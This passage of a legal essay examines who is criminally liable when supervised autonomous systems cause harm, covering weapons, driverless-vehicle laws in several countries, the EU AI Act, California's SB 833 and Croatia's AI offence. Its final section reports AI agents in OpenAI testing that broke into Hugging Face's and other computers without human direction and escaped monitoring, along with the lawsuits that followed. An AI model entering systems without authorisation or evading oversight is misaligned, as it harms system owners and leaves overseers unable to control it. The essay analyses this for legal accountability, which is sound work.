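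Putting a human supervisor on the loop partly fixes the problem with command responsibility by giving the commander a human subordinate. If the supervisor recognises the ambulance and deliberately lets the attack continue, he may commit a war crime, and a commander who should have known that he ignored such warnings may be liable too. If he was looking at another screen, he has probably committed no war crime, at least on Dörmann's view that failing to suspend an attack must show an intent to attack civilians. In that case the commander is not liable under Article 28, however badly she organised the supervision.

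### Proposals to adapt the law

Several lawyers propose adapting other doctrines instead. Zamani describes Paola Gaeta's proposal to treat the weapon as an unwitting intermediary, much as the law treats a person tricked into delivering a bomb. The human who used the weapon would be guilty if they had enough control over the circumstances and foresaw the likely result. This would cover a commander who exploits a drone's known inability to recognise ambulances, but it does little about one who never asked what the drone could recognise.

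Alice Giannini would go further and allow systematic indifference to civilian harm, in a weapon's design or oversight, to substitute for intent. This would cover a commander who never asked about such harm, but it would also blur the difference between wanting civilians to die and running a careless unit, which most legal systems punish very differently. A separate offence of negligent supervision, with a lower sentence, would describe more accurately what the commander did wrong. Bo's emphasis on negligent supervision and reckless reliance on opaque systems suggests a similar approach.

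Jonathan Kwik recommends thorough technical training, so that commanders understand a weapon's particular weaknesses and don't just have a vague sense that it might go wrong. This would prevent some deaths. It would also make prosecution easier, because it is hard to argue that a commander should have known about a weakness nobody had explained to her. If she has watched the drone misidentify ambulances during training, she is in much the same position as Vasquez after the exercises with the dummies.

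Another suggestion is to record the commander's instructions and legal reasoning in writing before the weapon is used. Kate Devitt calls this record an advance control directive. A court could compare it with what happened. Devitt accepts that software may misinterpret such instructions, in which case the record might help clear the commander.

Malik and colleagues would leave criminal law as it is and require governments to notify a parliamentary committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. The notice would describe the intended targets and foreseeable side effects, and the committee could question the officials who had reviewed the weapon. The committee could not convict anyone, but an official who had told it that a hospital network might be affected could not easily claim later that nobody had foreseen the risk.

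Rebecca Crootof's proposal for "war torts" would make the state pay for the harm without proof that any individual was guilty. This may help the people in the ambulance and their families more than a long search for a guilty commander.

### What a formal duty adds

If Vasquez had been a passenger watching the same programme in a driverless taxi, nobody would have charged her with Herzberg's death. Her inattention was a possible crime because she had a formal duty to supervise. If that duty is written precisely enough, a breach is also easier to prove, because the court can compare a rule such as "keep your eyes on the road" with a video of where she was looking.

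The duty does not make the other three questions any easier. If Vasquez had been watching the road and Herzberg had stepped out from behind a parked lorry one second before impact, Vasquez would have had the same duty but would have been innocent. Even if the law punished the breach itself, without proof of causation, a court would still have to ask whether the supervisor was able to comply.

A written duty can also influence whom prosecutors charge. Arizona could have required Uber, which already had the cameras, to review a sample of its operators' videos every week and remove anyone caught using a phone. Prosecutors could then have asked whether anyone had watched the recordings of Vasquez, without having to decide what a careful developer of self-driving cars would have done.

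## How laws define the supervisor's task

A legislature that requires human supervision of an autonomous system has to decide what the supervisor must do. It can require constant watching, as Uber did of its test drivers, or only that the supervisor be available when the system signals for help. The same choice has divided diplomats in negotiations over autonomous weapons. Lawmakers also have to decide who may supervise, how many systems one person may supervise, how that person can stop them, and whom to punish if supervision fails.

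Road traffic law has gone furthest in defining the supervisor's task. Much of it follows a scale from the engineering body SAE International, explained in *Regulating driving automation in the European Union* (Gless and Ligeti, 2023). At Levels 1 and 2, the car assists a driver who must supervise it constantly. A Level 3 car drives itself in some conditions, such as a traffic jam, but the driver must take over when it signals. A Level 4 car needs no driver within a limited area or set of conditions, because it can stop by itself if something fails. A Level 5 car could drive itself anywhere.

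### Germany's technical supervisor

Since 2021, Germany has allowed Level 4 vehicles to operate in officially approved areas. The rules are in the Road Traffic Act (*Straßenverkehrsgesetz*, 1909), last amended in May 2026. The keeper of such a vehicle must ensure that a "technical supervisor" carries out her duties. The supervisor must be a human who can switch off the self-driving function and approve manoeuvres.

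The Act requires the vehicle to operate without permanent monitoring, so the supervisor does not have to watch it. Her main duties begin when the vehicle signals her. She must assess any manoeuvre it proposes, switch off the self-driving function at once if the vehicle indicates that this is necessary, and respond to reports of faults. If the vehicle has stopped itself safely, she must contact the passengers and take any measures needed for road safety.

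Suppose a driverless shuttle comes up behind a parked lorry and can pass only by crossing a solid white line. Crossing the line would break traffic law, so the shuttle may not do it without its supervisor's approval. It must stop somewhere safe, switch on its hazard lights, propose a way round and send the supervisor the data she needs. She may approve the manoeuvre only if the data let her judge the situation and the manoeuvre would endanger nobody. If she orders a different manoeuvre that would endanger someone, the shuttle must not carry it out and must stay in a safe state. It cannot override a command to stop, however, and she or a passenger can deactivate it at any time. It must also stop if it loses its radio link.

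This arrangement avoids most of the time pressure that makes human supervisors fail, because the shuttle is standing still while she thinks. It does not help when the shuttle fails to detect a danger. If the software does not recognise a pedestrian, it sends no signal, and none of her listed duties requires her to be watching. A court might still expect her to press the button if she happened to see the pedestrian on a screen, since she has taken charge of a dangerous machine. The Act leaves that question to the general criminal law.

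A separate regulation, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (2022), sets out who may be a technical supervisor. She needs an engineering degree or a technician's qualification, training from the manufacturer and a driving licence. She may not have more than three penalty points on her driving record. She may use assistants with at least three years' experience in the field, who must retrain every year and pass a practical test with simulated breakdowns. The keeper must provide suitable rooms and computer systems.

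Neither her statutory duties nor these qualification rules limit how many vehicles she may supervise. If she has thirty, and each needs three minutes of her time every two hours, she is busy three-quarters of the time, so a vehicle that signals will usually have to wait. The delay matters a great deal if the signal means that she must deactivate a faulty vehicle at once, though it matters little for a shuttle parked behind a lorry. She could hardly be to blame for failing to answer two signals at the same time, but the keeper, who has to ensure that someone performs her tasks, could have hired a second supervisor.

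The regulation is much stricter about test vehicles. A company that wants to test a self-driving function must show how it will monitor the vehicle permanently, using a reliable driver or, for a driverless vehicle, a technical supervisor on site. Under these rules, Rafaela Vasquez would have had to watch constantly in Germany too. The distinction makes sense because engineers know least about a vehicle's mistakes while they are still testing it, though it also means people must do the most demanding kind of supervision when the machine is least predictable.

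German law treats the driver of a Level 3 car differently again. He remains the driver in law even when the car is steering. He may turn his attention away from the traffic, but must take over without delay when the car prompts him, or when he should recognise from obvious circumstances that the conditions for using the system no longer hold. This creates a mild form of the control dilemma, since he may read a newspaper but must still notice if the motorway ends. Courts may have few chances to decide what counts as obvious, because Mercedes-Benz and BMW announced early in 2026 that they would drop their Level 3 systems due to high costs and low demand, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (2026) by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages.

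### Whom German law punishes

The operating regulation lists the breaches that the authorities can fine. They include running a driverless vehicle without approval and failing to hand over documents, but not a supervisor's failure to respond to a signal. If she ignores one and someone dies, prosecutors would have to use the ordinary offence of negligent homicide. They could cite her statutory duties to show what she should have done and when. The keeper must store data on her interventions, on accidents and near misses, and on commands sent to the vehicle, so a court could compare the time of the signal with the time of her response.

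Kleemann and Arzt (2021), in *Das Gesetz zum „autonomen“ Fahren in Deutschland*, observe that the law makes keepers rather than drivers mainly responsible, and that a private owner could hardly fulfil a keeper's duties. In practice, most keepers will therefore be companies. But Gless and Ligeti note that Germany still rejects corporate criminal liability, so prosecutors who blame the keeper for having too few supervisors must find an individual manager who was at fault.

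German civil law makes it harder to hold a technical supervisor liable than an ordinary driver. Courts presume that a driver was at fault in an accident unless he shows that he took proper care. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages explain that this presumption does not apply to a technical supervisor, who is liable only if she culpably breached her duties. The victim can still recover money from the vehicle's keeper, who is liable without fault, and from the keeper's insurer. Because compensation does not depend on finding the supervisor at fault, there is one less reason to examine her conduct.

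### The British user-in-charge

The United Kingdom's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* will allow vehicles that can drive themselves "safely and legally" in the places and conditions they are intended for. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that a company, called the authorised self-driving entity, will be responsible for how each vehicle drives. The Act treats vehicles with a person ready to take control differently from those without one.

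Part 2 of the Act, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* (2024), defines the "user-in-charge" as a person in the vehicle who is in a position to control it but is letting it drive itself. The way it drives cannot make her guilty of an offence. If it runs a red light and hits a cyclist, she is not guilty of dangerous driving, even if she was watching a film and an attentive person would have braked. The case against Vasquez was based on her inattention, but a British user-in-charge has no general duty to watch the road that could support such a case.

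She still counts as the driver for other purposes. The immunity does not cover offences concerning a driver's condition or qualifications, so she cannot travel drunk even when the car is driving itself. It also does not cover unpaid tolls or leaving the car parked illegally, and she loses it if she deliberately tampers with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it shouldn't.

The main exception concerns handovers. Suppose the car runs into fog and issues a "transition demand" that gives her ten seconds to take control. She is immune if it hits a barrier after eight seconds, but normally not if she ignores the demand and it hits the barrier after fifteen. Even then, *Criminal liability for vehicle use* does not attribute to her anything the car did by itself, so prosecutors must prove an ordinary driving offence, such as careless driving. She also keeps her immunity if the offence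 resulted from the car failing to meet certain requirements in its authorisation.

Ten seconds would have been enough for most drivers in the take-over experiments. The burden of proof is more troubling. The user must prove that she was the user-in-charge and that the transition period had not ended. The evidence will usually be in the car's data, which the company that built the system may control. If she argues that the car breached its own requirements, she only has to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt.

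The Act also makes her responsible for a decision that she can take without hurry. She commits an offence if she switches on the self-driving feature when a careful user would see that the vehicle's state makes this dangerous, for instance because ice covers the sensors. If someone dies as a result, the maximum sentence is life imprisonment. People can reliably check the sensors before setting off, but they cannot reliably watch a motorway for three hours in case the car makes a mistake.

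### Vehicles with nobody in charge

A vehicle with no user-in-charge must have a licensed operator to oversee its journey. *Criminal liability for vehicle use* makes it an offence to use a vehicle on the road with neither a person in a position to control it nor such an operator. The maximum sentence is two years, rising to five if the vehicle seriously injures someone and to life if it kills someone. The accused has a defence if they prove that they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that oversight was missing.

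For this offence, the prosecution must show that the vehicle caused the death while someone was using it without a driver or licensed oversight. It does not have to show that an operator who was watching would have had time to stop the vehicle and prevent the death, which is the hardest point to prove against a negligent supervisor.

However, the offence is aimed at whoever puts an unsupervised vehicle on the road, not at a supervisor who looks away. It also fits badly where a licensed operator oversees a journey poorly. If a licensed company had one employee for 200 vehicles, prosecutors would have to argue that nobody was really overseeing the journey, and the company would reply that its oversight was poor but did exist. The regulator could deal with this more easily through the company's licence.

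Companies face criminal liability mainly for what they tell the authorities. Part 1 makes it an offence to withhold information about an automated vehicle's safety or to give false information about it, and the offence is more serious if someone dies or is seriously injured. If a developer knows that its cars sometimes mistake cyclists for road signs and leaves this out of its safety case, prosecutors can compare what its engineers wrote to one another with what the company told the regulator. They don't have to identify the line of code that caused a crash. But a company that never investigated the problem may have nothing to withhold, so this offence works only if the regulator also requires testing.

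No British court has ruled on any of this. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still marks some provisions as prospective, meaning that they are not yet in force or that a change to them has no start date yet. The government has postponed full operation of the scheme from 2026 to late 2027.

### France, Singapore and Japan

France changed its highway code in 2021 so that drivers are not criminally responsible for the manoeuvres an automated system makes while it is driving in the conditions it is meant for. Drivers must remain able to respond to a request to take over, and become responsible again if they ignore it. They must also respond to police instructions and to emergency vehicles.

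The French rules differ most from the British ones in who can be held responsible in the driver's place. In France, if the system injures or kills someone while it is driving, the manufacturer can be guilty of involuntary injury or homicide, the same kind of offence a driver would otherwise face, provided the prosecution proves that the manufacturer was at fault. In Britain, the company answers mainly to its regulator and for the information it supplies. The French model will seem fairer to a victim's family, but proving fault remains a problem. A manufacturer that tested its system thoroughly and could not have foreseen the failure should be acquitted.

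Giannini and Kwik compare France and the United Kingdom with Singapore in their study of how to fix gaps in negligence law. They wrote after the Law Commissions had published their recommendations but before Parliament passed the British Act. In Singapore, a law reform committee had discussed borrowing from workplace safety law, which requires whoever runs a dangerous activity to take reasonably practicable precautions. An employer can breach such a duty before anyone gets hurt.

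Courts would consider different questions about the same crash under the three approaches. A French court would ask whether the manufacturer's fault caused the death. A court applying a duty modelled on workplace safety could convict the operator for missing precautions, even if it was unclear whether they would have saved the victim. In Britain, much would depend on whether the car was driving itself at the time and on what its maker had disclosed. The workplace model seems the most useful for systems that learn, because the prosecution does not have to trace a particular mistake. But it gives companies less certainty, because what is "reasonably practicable" has to be worked out for each machine.

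Japan has allowed driverless services on its roads since an amendment took effect in April 2023. The operator needs a permit and must appoint a supervisor, who can be in the vehicle or work remotely. A remote supervisor must continuously monitor whether the equipment that shows her the vehicle and its surroundings is working, and must end the automated driving if it isn't. This duty doesn't require her to watch every movement of the vehicle, but it guards against a frozen camera feed, which would leave her unable to supervise.

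### Common rules for Europe

When a car crosses from Strasbourg into Germany, its EU technical approval remains valid, but French criminal law no longer applies to its manufacturer. Gless and Ligeti want the EU to set minimum rules on criminal liability for automated driving. They see little need for new law where someone deliberately uses a car as a weapon, since courts can already treat the car as that person's tool. Their concern is negligence, because national doctrines on it differ.

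Legal systems differ on whether a second person's mistake clears the first person of responsibility. Suppose a manufacturer's badly designed software steers a car towards a barrier, and the car alerts the driver, who is watching a video and does not respond. A court might hold that the driver's failure breaks the chain of causation and clears the manufacturer. Under German doctrine, a later mistake does not always clear a careless first actor. Gless and Ligeti mention the fear that drivers will become a "legal crumple zone". That danger is greatest where the law lets the last human mistake clear everyone who made an earlier one.

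One proposal would derive criminal duties from existing EU technical rules. Manufacturers would have to test their systems before selling them, monitor them afterwards and respond to reports of dangerous behaviour. If cars of one model kept misreading roadworks, the manufacturer would have to investigate, change the software and, if that failed, take the cars off the market. A manufacturer that did nothing could be guilty of negligent or even intentional homicide by omission. One that met the strict EU standards could count as having taken due care, despite known remaining risks. Users would be liable if they failed to respond to takeover requests or neglected other duties that came with the system.

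The EU has limited power to legislate on these offences. It can set minimum rules on crimes in areas it has already harmonised, if criminal law is essential to making its policy work. Gless and Ligeti think automated driving qualifies, because EU law already covers vehicle approval, cybersecurity and the reporting of incidents. Alternatively, national governments could add these offences to the EU treaty's list of serious cross-border crimes, as they did in 2022 for breaches of EU sanctions.

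Gless and Ligeti argue that some of the harm is too grave for the EU to wait and see whether fines and civil claims are enough before it adopts common criminal rules. Their argument is persuasive for a company that knowingly leaves lethal software on the road. It is less persuasive for prevention in general, because an authority that withdraws a model's approval can take every car of that model off the road within days, whereas a homicide trial may take years and concern only one car. Common criminal rules would be most useful for making responsibility less likely to depend on which side of a border the car was on.

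### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to "high-risk" AI, such as software that screens job applicants or helps decide who receives public benefits. Providers, the companies that develop these systems or put them on the market, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The design must let those people understand the system's limits, monitor it, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The provider can build some oversight measures into the system and leave others to the deployer, the organisation using it.

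A separate article requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and its context, and neither provision requires someone to watch every system constantly. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera to a database, the Act specifically requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, though it allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

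When the Act was still a draft, Gless and Ligeti expected its oversight rules to strengthen the role of people in Level 3 and Level 4 cars. The final Act does not apply Article 14 directly to vehicles covered by the EU's type-approval rules, but it requires the Commission to take the article's requirements into account when it writes future rules for those vehicles. The new standards of care they hoped to build on Article 14 will therefore have to come through vehicle law.

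The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the EU's governments and Parliament agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The Act itself creates no crime, so an employee who misses an error does not commit an offence under Article 14. A provider or deployer that neglects its oversight duties risks an administrative fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company. A national court might still use Article 14 as evidence of what a careful company would have done. If a hospital had never trained the doctor assigned to oversee its diagnostic software, prosecutors could point to a written standard that the hospital had failed to meet.

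### Awareness of automation bias

Article 14 of the EU AI Act names automation bias, which is unusual for a statute. The provider must enable the people overseeing a system to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on its output. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier argue that this puts too much emphasis on providers and on awareness. People's reliance on a machine also depends on its design and on the setting in which they use it. The deployer controls much of that setting, including how many cases each reviewer handles a day, which a provider can't change by adding warnings to the system.

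Laux and Ruschemeier also doubt that authorities can enforce a duty to make people aware of their bias. An inspector can check whether a company ran a training course, but would struggle to establish whether a reviewer was aware of her bias when she accepted a particular result. They ask whether the law should instead regulate the risk of bias directly. They want the technical standards that support the Act to draw on research into how people work with AI, and want both providers and deployers to be accountable for the result.

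A study by Dissanayake and colleagues supports these doubts. The programmers they tested knew the limits of the automatic checks but still missed most of the hidden defects. A legislature could instead require companies to test their reviewers with planted errors.

Awareness training could worsen a supervisor's legal position. Once she has signed a form confirming that she understands automation bias, a prosecutor can argue that she foresaw the danger of trusting the machine. But the form is not evidence that she could overcome the bias on the four-hundredth case of the day.

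### California's attempt at constant monitoring

California's SB 833 came closest to a general rule that people must watch AI in real time and approve what it does. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced the bill in 2025 to cover AI systems that help run critical infrastructure, such as dams, power supplies and emergency services. A statement on the California State Senate website, *Senate approves McNerney's bill to ensure human oversight of AI*, described it as potentially the first such law in the United States.

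According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), the bill applied only to state agencies, so it would not have covered a private power company. Each agency had to ensure that a person monitored the system in real time and approved every plan or action before the system carried it out. The agency also had to put at least one employee in charge of this oversight. That employee would take annual training, assess the system's safety every year and send a summary to the state's Department of Technology. The public would have no right to see the summary.

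An exception considerably weakened the approval rule. If the responsible employees found that prior approval would substantially disrupt the system's operation, the agency could review the system's actions periodically instead. For example, if software at a water agency proposed ten valve adjustments a minute, a reviewer would have six seconds for each, and the agency could reasonably call prior approval disruptive. The exception would therefore have applied most readily to systems that act too fast for people to check.

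McNerney presented the bill as putting a human in the loop. An agency that used the exception would have had a human on the loop, because someone would still have had to monitor the system in real time. But the duties that the committee listed did not expressly give that person the power to stop it. She might have watched the software open the wrong valve and had to telephone someone else. Nor did the listed duties include any criminal penalty, so a prosecutor would have had to find an offence elsewhere. (A different Californian law, AB 316, prevents civil defendants from pleading that an AI system acted autonomously.)

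The Senate passed SB 833 by 37 votes to none, and the Assembly committee approved it by 15 to none. The industry group TechNet had led the opposition, but it seems to have objected mainly to an incident-reporting system, which McNerney agreed to remove. The bill then stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee, which examines what bills will cost. LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025) lists the postponement of a hearing on 29 August 2025 as the last action.

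In 2026 McNerney tried again with a bill on AI oversight and worker protection at utilities. It met some opposition in committee, and on 28 May the Senate moved it to the inactive file at his request, according to LegiScan's *CA SB1011* (2026). Neither record gives a reason. The unanimous votes for SB 833 suggest that requiring human oversight is popular, but less so once someone has to estimate the cost.

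### Croatia's new offence

Croatia has taken the opposite approach to the EU AI Act by adding an AI offence to its criminal code. Article 215a covers the development and use of AI systems, and causing danger is part of the offence. It follows an older provision on endangering life or property through dangerous acts or means.

An offence of causing danger, like the endangerment charge in Vasquez's case, does not require prosecutors to prove that the defendant caused a death or injury. They could also prosecute after a near miss. But liability would then depend on what counts as a danger and who counts as having caused it.

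The American Chamber of Commerce in Croatia objects that the Croatian article is unclear on both points. Its position paper, *Criminal Liability Framework in the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, criticises the broad range of people who might be liable and calls the concept of "causing danger" vague. The chamber wants the law to tie liability to breaches of particular safety and regulatory duties, define the most serious misuses of AI, and keep criminal punishment as a last resort.

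The chamber's objection is sound, though its members have an obvious interest in narrower liability. The objection applies to employees at least as much as to companies. Suppose a Croatian firm ran the twenty-one delivery robots. The engineer created a risk by rewarding speed, the manager by assigning too few supervisors, and the supervisor perhaps by looking at the wrong screen. Under a broadly worded offence, none of them could easily know in advance what the law required of them, but they could learn this from a list of duties like Germany's.

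If the offence covers only breaches of existing duties, a company could not be guilty of failing to test whether its robots take shortcuts unless a regulation required that test. A legislature could reduce this problem by adding a general duty to take reasonable precautions and reserving prison for people who knew of a serious danger and ignored it.

### Watching, availability and blame

These laws have settled on quite different jobs for the person they rely on:

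| Rules | Who supervises | What that person must do | How to stop the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, approved driverless vehicle | A qualified technical supervisor | Respond to signals | Deactivate it at any time |
| Germany, test vehicle | A driver or supervisor on the spot | Watch permanently | Override it on the spot |
| UK, user-in-charge | A person in the vehicle | Respond to a transition demand | Take control |
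| UK, no user-in-charge | A licensed operator | Oversee the journey | Depends on the licensing rules |
| France, automated car | The driver | Respond to a takeover request | Take control |
| Japan, driverless service | A supervisor on board or remote | If remote, monitor the viewing equipment | End the automated driving |
| EU AI Act | People chosen by the deployer | Oversee in proportion to the risk | Stop button or similar procedure |
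| California's SB 833 | A person at a state agency | Monitor in real time and normally approve each action | Refuse approval, where required |

Only the German test rules and SB 833 clearly require the supervisor to watch the system itself constantly. Most of the others require only that the supervisor be available, at least after the authorities have approved the system. This fits the evidence on human attention, but it changes who may be held criminally responsible when something goes wrong.

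If the law requires constant watching, the supervisor of the twenty-one robots breaches her duty as soon as she looks away from the relevant screen. Prosecutors would still have to prove that her lapse was negligent and that she could have prevented the death, but they would investigate her first. German law, the AI Act and SB 833 set no maximum number of systems per supervisor, so an employer could give her more robots than she can watch without breaking a numerical limit.

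If the supervisor only had to be available, the fatal turn would not put her in breach, because the robot never signalled. She would be at fault if she had ignored an alarm or left her post. Investigators would have to find out why the robot did not detect the danger and who had approved it for use. Under French law, the manufacturer could be a defendant. Under British law, the regulator could act, and the offences of withholding information could apply. German prosecutors would have to find an individual who was negligent under the general law.

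## Software agents that acted without supervision

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI says that no human directed the attack. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* that, by OpenAI's own account, the company learned of the attack only days later, when Hugging Face told it. Anthropic and Meta have also found that their agents hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

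A person who did the same thing would almost certainly face criminal charges. It is much less clear whether anyone at OpenAI, or the company itself, committed a crime.

### A hacking law written for people

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal hacking law in the United States, makes it a crime, among other things, to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Under Justice Department policy, prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew at the time the facts that made the access unauthorised (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*).

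Suppose prosecutors charged the engineer who started the July test. She knew that OpenAI had no permission to enter Hugging Face's servers. But if she did not know that the agents were on those servers, she could not have known that any unauthorised access was taking place.

Leonard Bailey, who once headed the cybersecurity unit in the Justice Department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he would not consider a charge under the Act as it stands. He also doubts that an amendment would help, because he thinks hacking laws should be neutral between technologies. A legislature could meet that objection by making it a crime to recklessly run any program, whether an AI agent or older software, that breaks into someone else's computer. Such a law might also catch a student whose badly written script got past a login page, so the offence would need a threshold of serious harm.

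Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said at a Senate hearing that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the published reports on OpenAI would make them read like "a criminal indictment containing the defendant's own confession of guilt". American federal courts can convict a company of a crime that an employee commits in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit, even if the managers didn't know about it.

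But by substituting an employee for the software agent, Ohm adds the knowledge that the prosecution lacks. An employee who broke into Hugging Face would know that he had no permission, and a court could attribute his knowledge to OpenAI. Criminal law does not recognise a software agent as knowing anything, so there is no knowledge to attribute. The comparison is a good argument for changing the law, since a company should not escape liability by giving a job to software, but it does not show that existing law covers the case.

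### Whether repetition makes the risk known

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer who specialises in AI governance, thinks companies can no longer claim they did not know their agents were capable of this. She told Johnson that only the first company whose agents did it could say so. After the second, third or fourth incident, in her view, another one is at least "knowing".

This argument is stronger for recklessness than for knowledge. Suppose a company runs 100,000 tests a year and one in 10,000 ends with an agent entering someone else's computer. The company can be practically certain that this will happen about ten times, but it does not know when or to whose computer. The builders of a long tunnel may also be practically certain that a worker will die, yet courts do not treat the death as a knowing killing. They ask whether the builders took proper precautions. A company that keeps running such tests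 without better precautions is reckless, because it is consciously taking a serious risk, but the Act requires more than recklessness for the access itself.

Repetition also matters only if the company noticed the earlier incidents. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health portal without authorisation. OpenAI discovered this on 11 August, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, so the incident could not have warned anyone at the company in July. Kajunju's argument is much stronger for incidents after the summer of 2026, because by then the whole industry had read about Hugging Face.

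### The recklessness provision

Lawyers writing on Mondaq (2026) point to another part of the Act, section 1030(a)(5)(B), which covers someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation and "recklessly causes damage" as a result. They suggest that a prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to give a highly capable model a hacking task, remove its safeguards and leave it some connection to the outside world.

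That may well be reckless, but the recklessness standard applies only to the damage. The prosecution must still prove that the access was intentional, which is the same difficulty as before.

The lawyers cite two cases in support of a charge. In *United States v. Morris* (1991), an appeal court upheld the conviction of a man whose self-copying program had spread through university, government and military computers without further instructions from him. In *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), a civil case, a court let a claim proceed against a carmaker whose remote software update had allegedly damaged a customer's car. Both cases show that defendants can be liable for damage they did not intend. But Morris wrote his program to enter other people's computers, and Porsche chose to send the update. Neither court had to decide whether someone who starts a program is liable when they did not expect it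 to gain access.

In June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order may lead to more investigations, but it cannot remove an element of the offence.

Lawyers writing on Mondaq advise companies to record every decision to reduce an agent's safeguards, including the risks considered and who approved it. They think the record can help rebut an accusation of recklessness, but it could also help the prosecution. If it shows that an engineer warned that the agent might escape and a manager approved the test anyway, prosecutors have written evidence that the manager knew of the risk.

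### What California's AB 316 changes

A civil claimant usually does not have to prove a crime. Under a California statute, AB 316, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system also cannot defend a civil claim by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

The company can still dispute causation and foreseeability. Suppose a hospital sues a developer because an agent deleted its appointment records. The developer cannot simply reply that the agent acted on its own, but it may argue that a fault in the hospital's database deleted the records, or that nobody could have foreseen that the agent, given its task, would access a hospital's systems.

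Under AB 316, a defendant cannot use the machine's autonomy as a complete defense, but may still offer the machine's unpredictability as evidence that the harm was unforeseeable. This second argument restores much of Matthias's responsibility gap. The statute makes more difference where similar harm has happened before, because evidence of unpredictability is then weak.

### The suit by Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology

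On 29 September 2026, the New York non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco, relying partly on AB 316. LASST asks the court to bar OpenAI and the AI agents it builds from accessing computer systems without authorisation, but does not seek damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CNBC report that this appears to be the first public case seeking to hold an AI developer liable for harm caused by its rogue systems. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

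Hugging Face is not a party. LASST says it can sue because it had to divert staff and money to deal with the hack. OpenAI may dispute this, since the agents did not enter LASST's servers.

LASST's claim also depends on the mental element. LASST is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets claimants challenge business practices that break other laws, in this case the state's anti-hacking statute. That statute covers people who knowingly access a computer without permission or knowingly cause such access. LASST must therefore show some form of knowledge, though not beyond reasonable doubt, because the case is civil. The wording about causing access may help its case, because LASST would not have to prove that anyone at OpenAI personally accessed Hugging Face's servers.

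An order of the kind LASST wants would give OpenAI a specific duty, and a judge could punish the company for disobeying it. But the order would specify only the result to avoid. An order requiring tests to stop automatically whenever an agent leaves its permitted environment would be easier to obey and enforce.

### California's own suit

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes its factual allegations on "information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for facts they believe but do not know first-hand. OpenAI disputes the suit, and no court has tested the allegations.

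California claims that OpenAI broke the Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about its safeguards and by letting agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms or threatens a considerable number of people. The state considers the potential harm greater than the social value of unsafe testing (International Business Times UK, *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, 2026).

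According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This does not mean there were 80 successful attacks.

Bonta calls the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI has described such attacks as "dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Both descriptions could be true. If nobody directed the agents, that is a good answer to an accusation of intentional hacking but a poor one to an accusation of carelessness, which does not depend on whether anyone wanted the harm.

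The state also alleges that, in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. The state can leave both possibilities open in a civil complaint, but a criminal prosecutor would have to choose, because someone who saw the signs and ignored them may have been reckless, while someone who missed them was negligent at most.

California also says that OpenAI promised constant oversight of its experiments but did not provide it. NPR reports that the company admitted after the attack that it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers thought important. For this part of the case, the state can compare OpenAI's public statements with what the company's staff were doing, much as British prosecutors could compare a carmaker's safety case with its engineers' messages. The state does not have to prove what an agent would do or why.

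The state asks for penalties of $2,500 against each of two defendants for every violation. If each of 80 incidents counted as one violation, the penalties would total $400,000, which would hardly affect a company of OpenAI's size. A court might count far more violations, for instance by treating each misleading statement as a separate one. The state also wants the court to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its testing, which could cost the company much more.

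OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI developer has found. This may be a fair complaint about whom the state chose to sue, but it doesn't rule out carelessness, because a whole industry can be careless.

A coalition of attorneys general from other states had already complained, in a letter of 4 August, that OpenAI had never confirmed that its isolated testing environment was in fact isolated, according to the copy signed by the Iowa Attorney General (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* reports that the coalition wanted the company to stop such tests until it could show that they were safe. Alabama then issued a subpoena over what its attorney general called a "complete lack of oversight" (*Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

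### An alert that did not stop the agent

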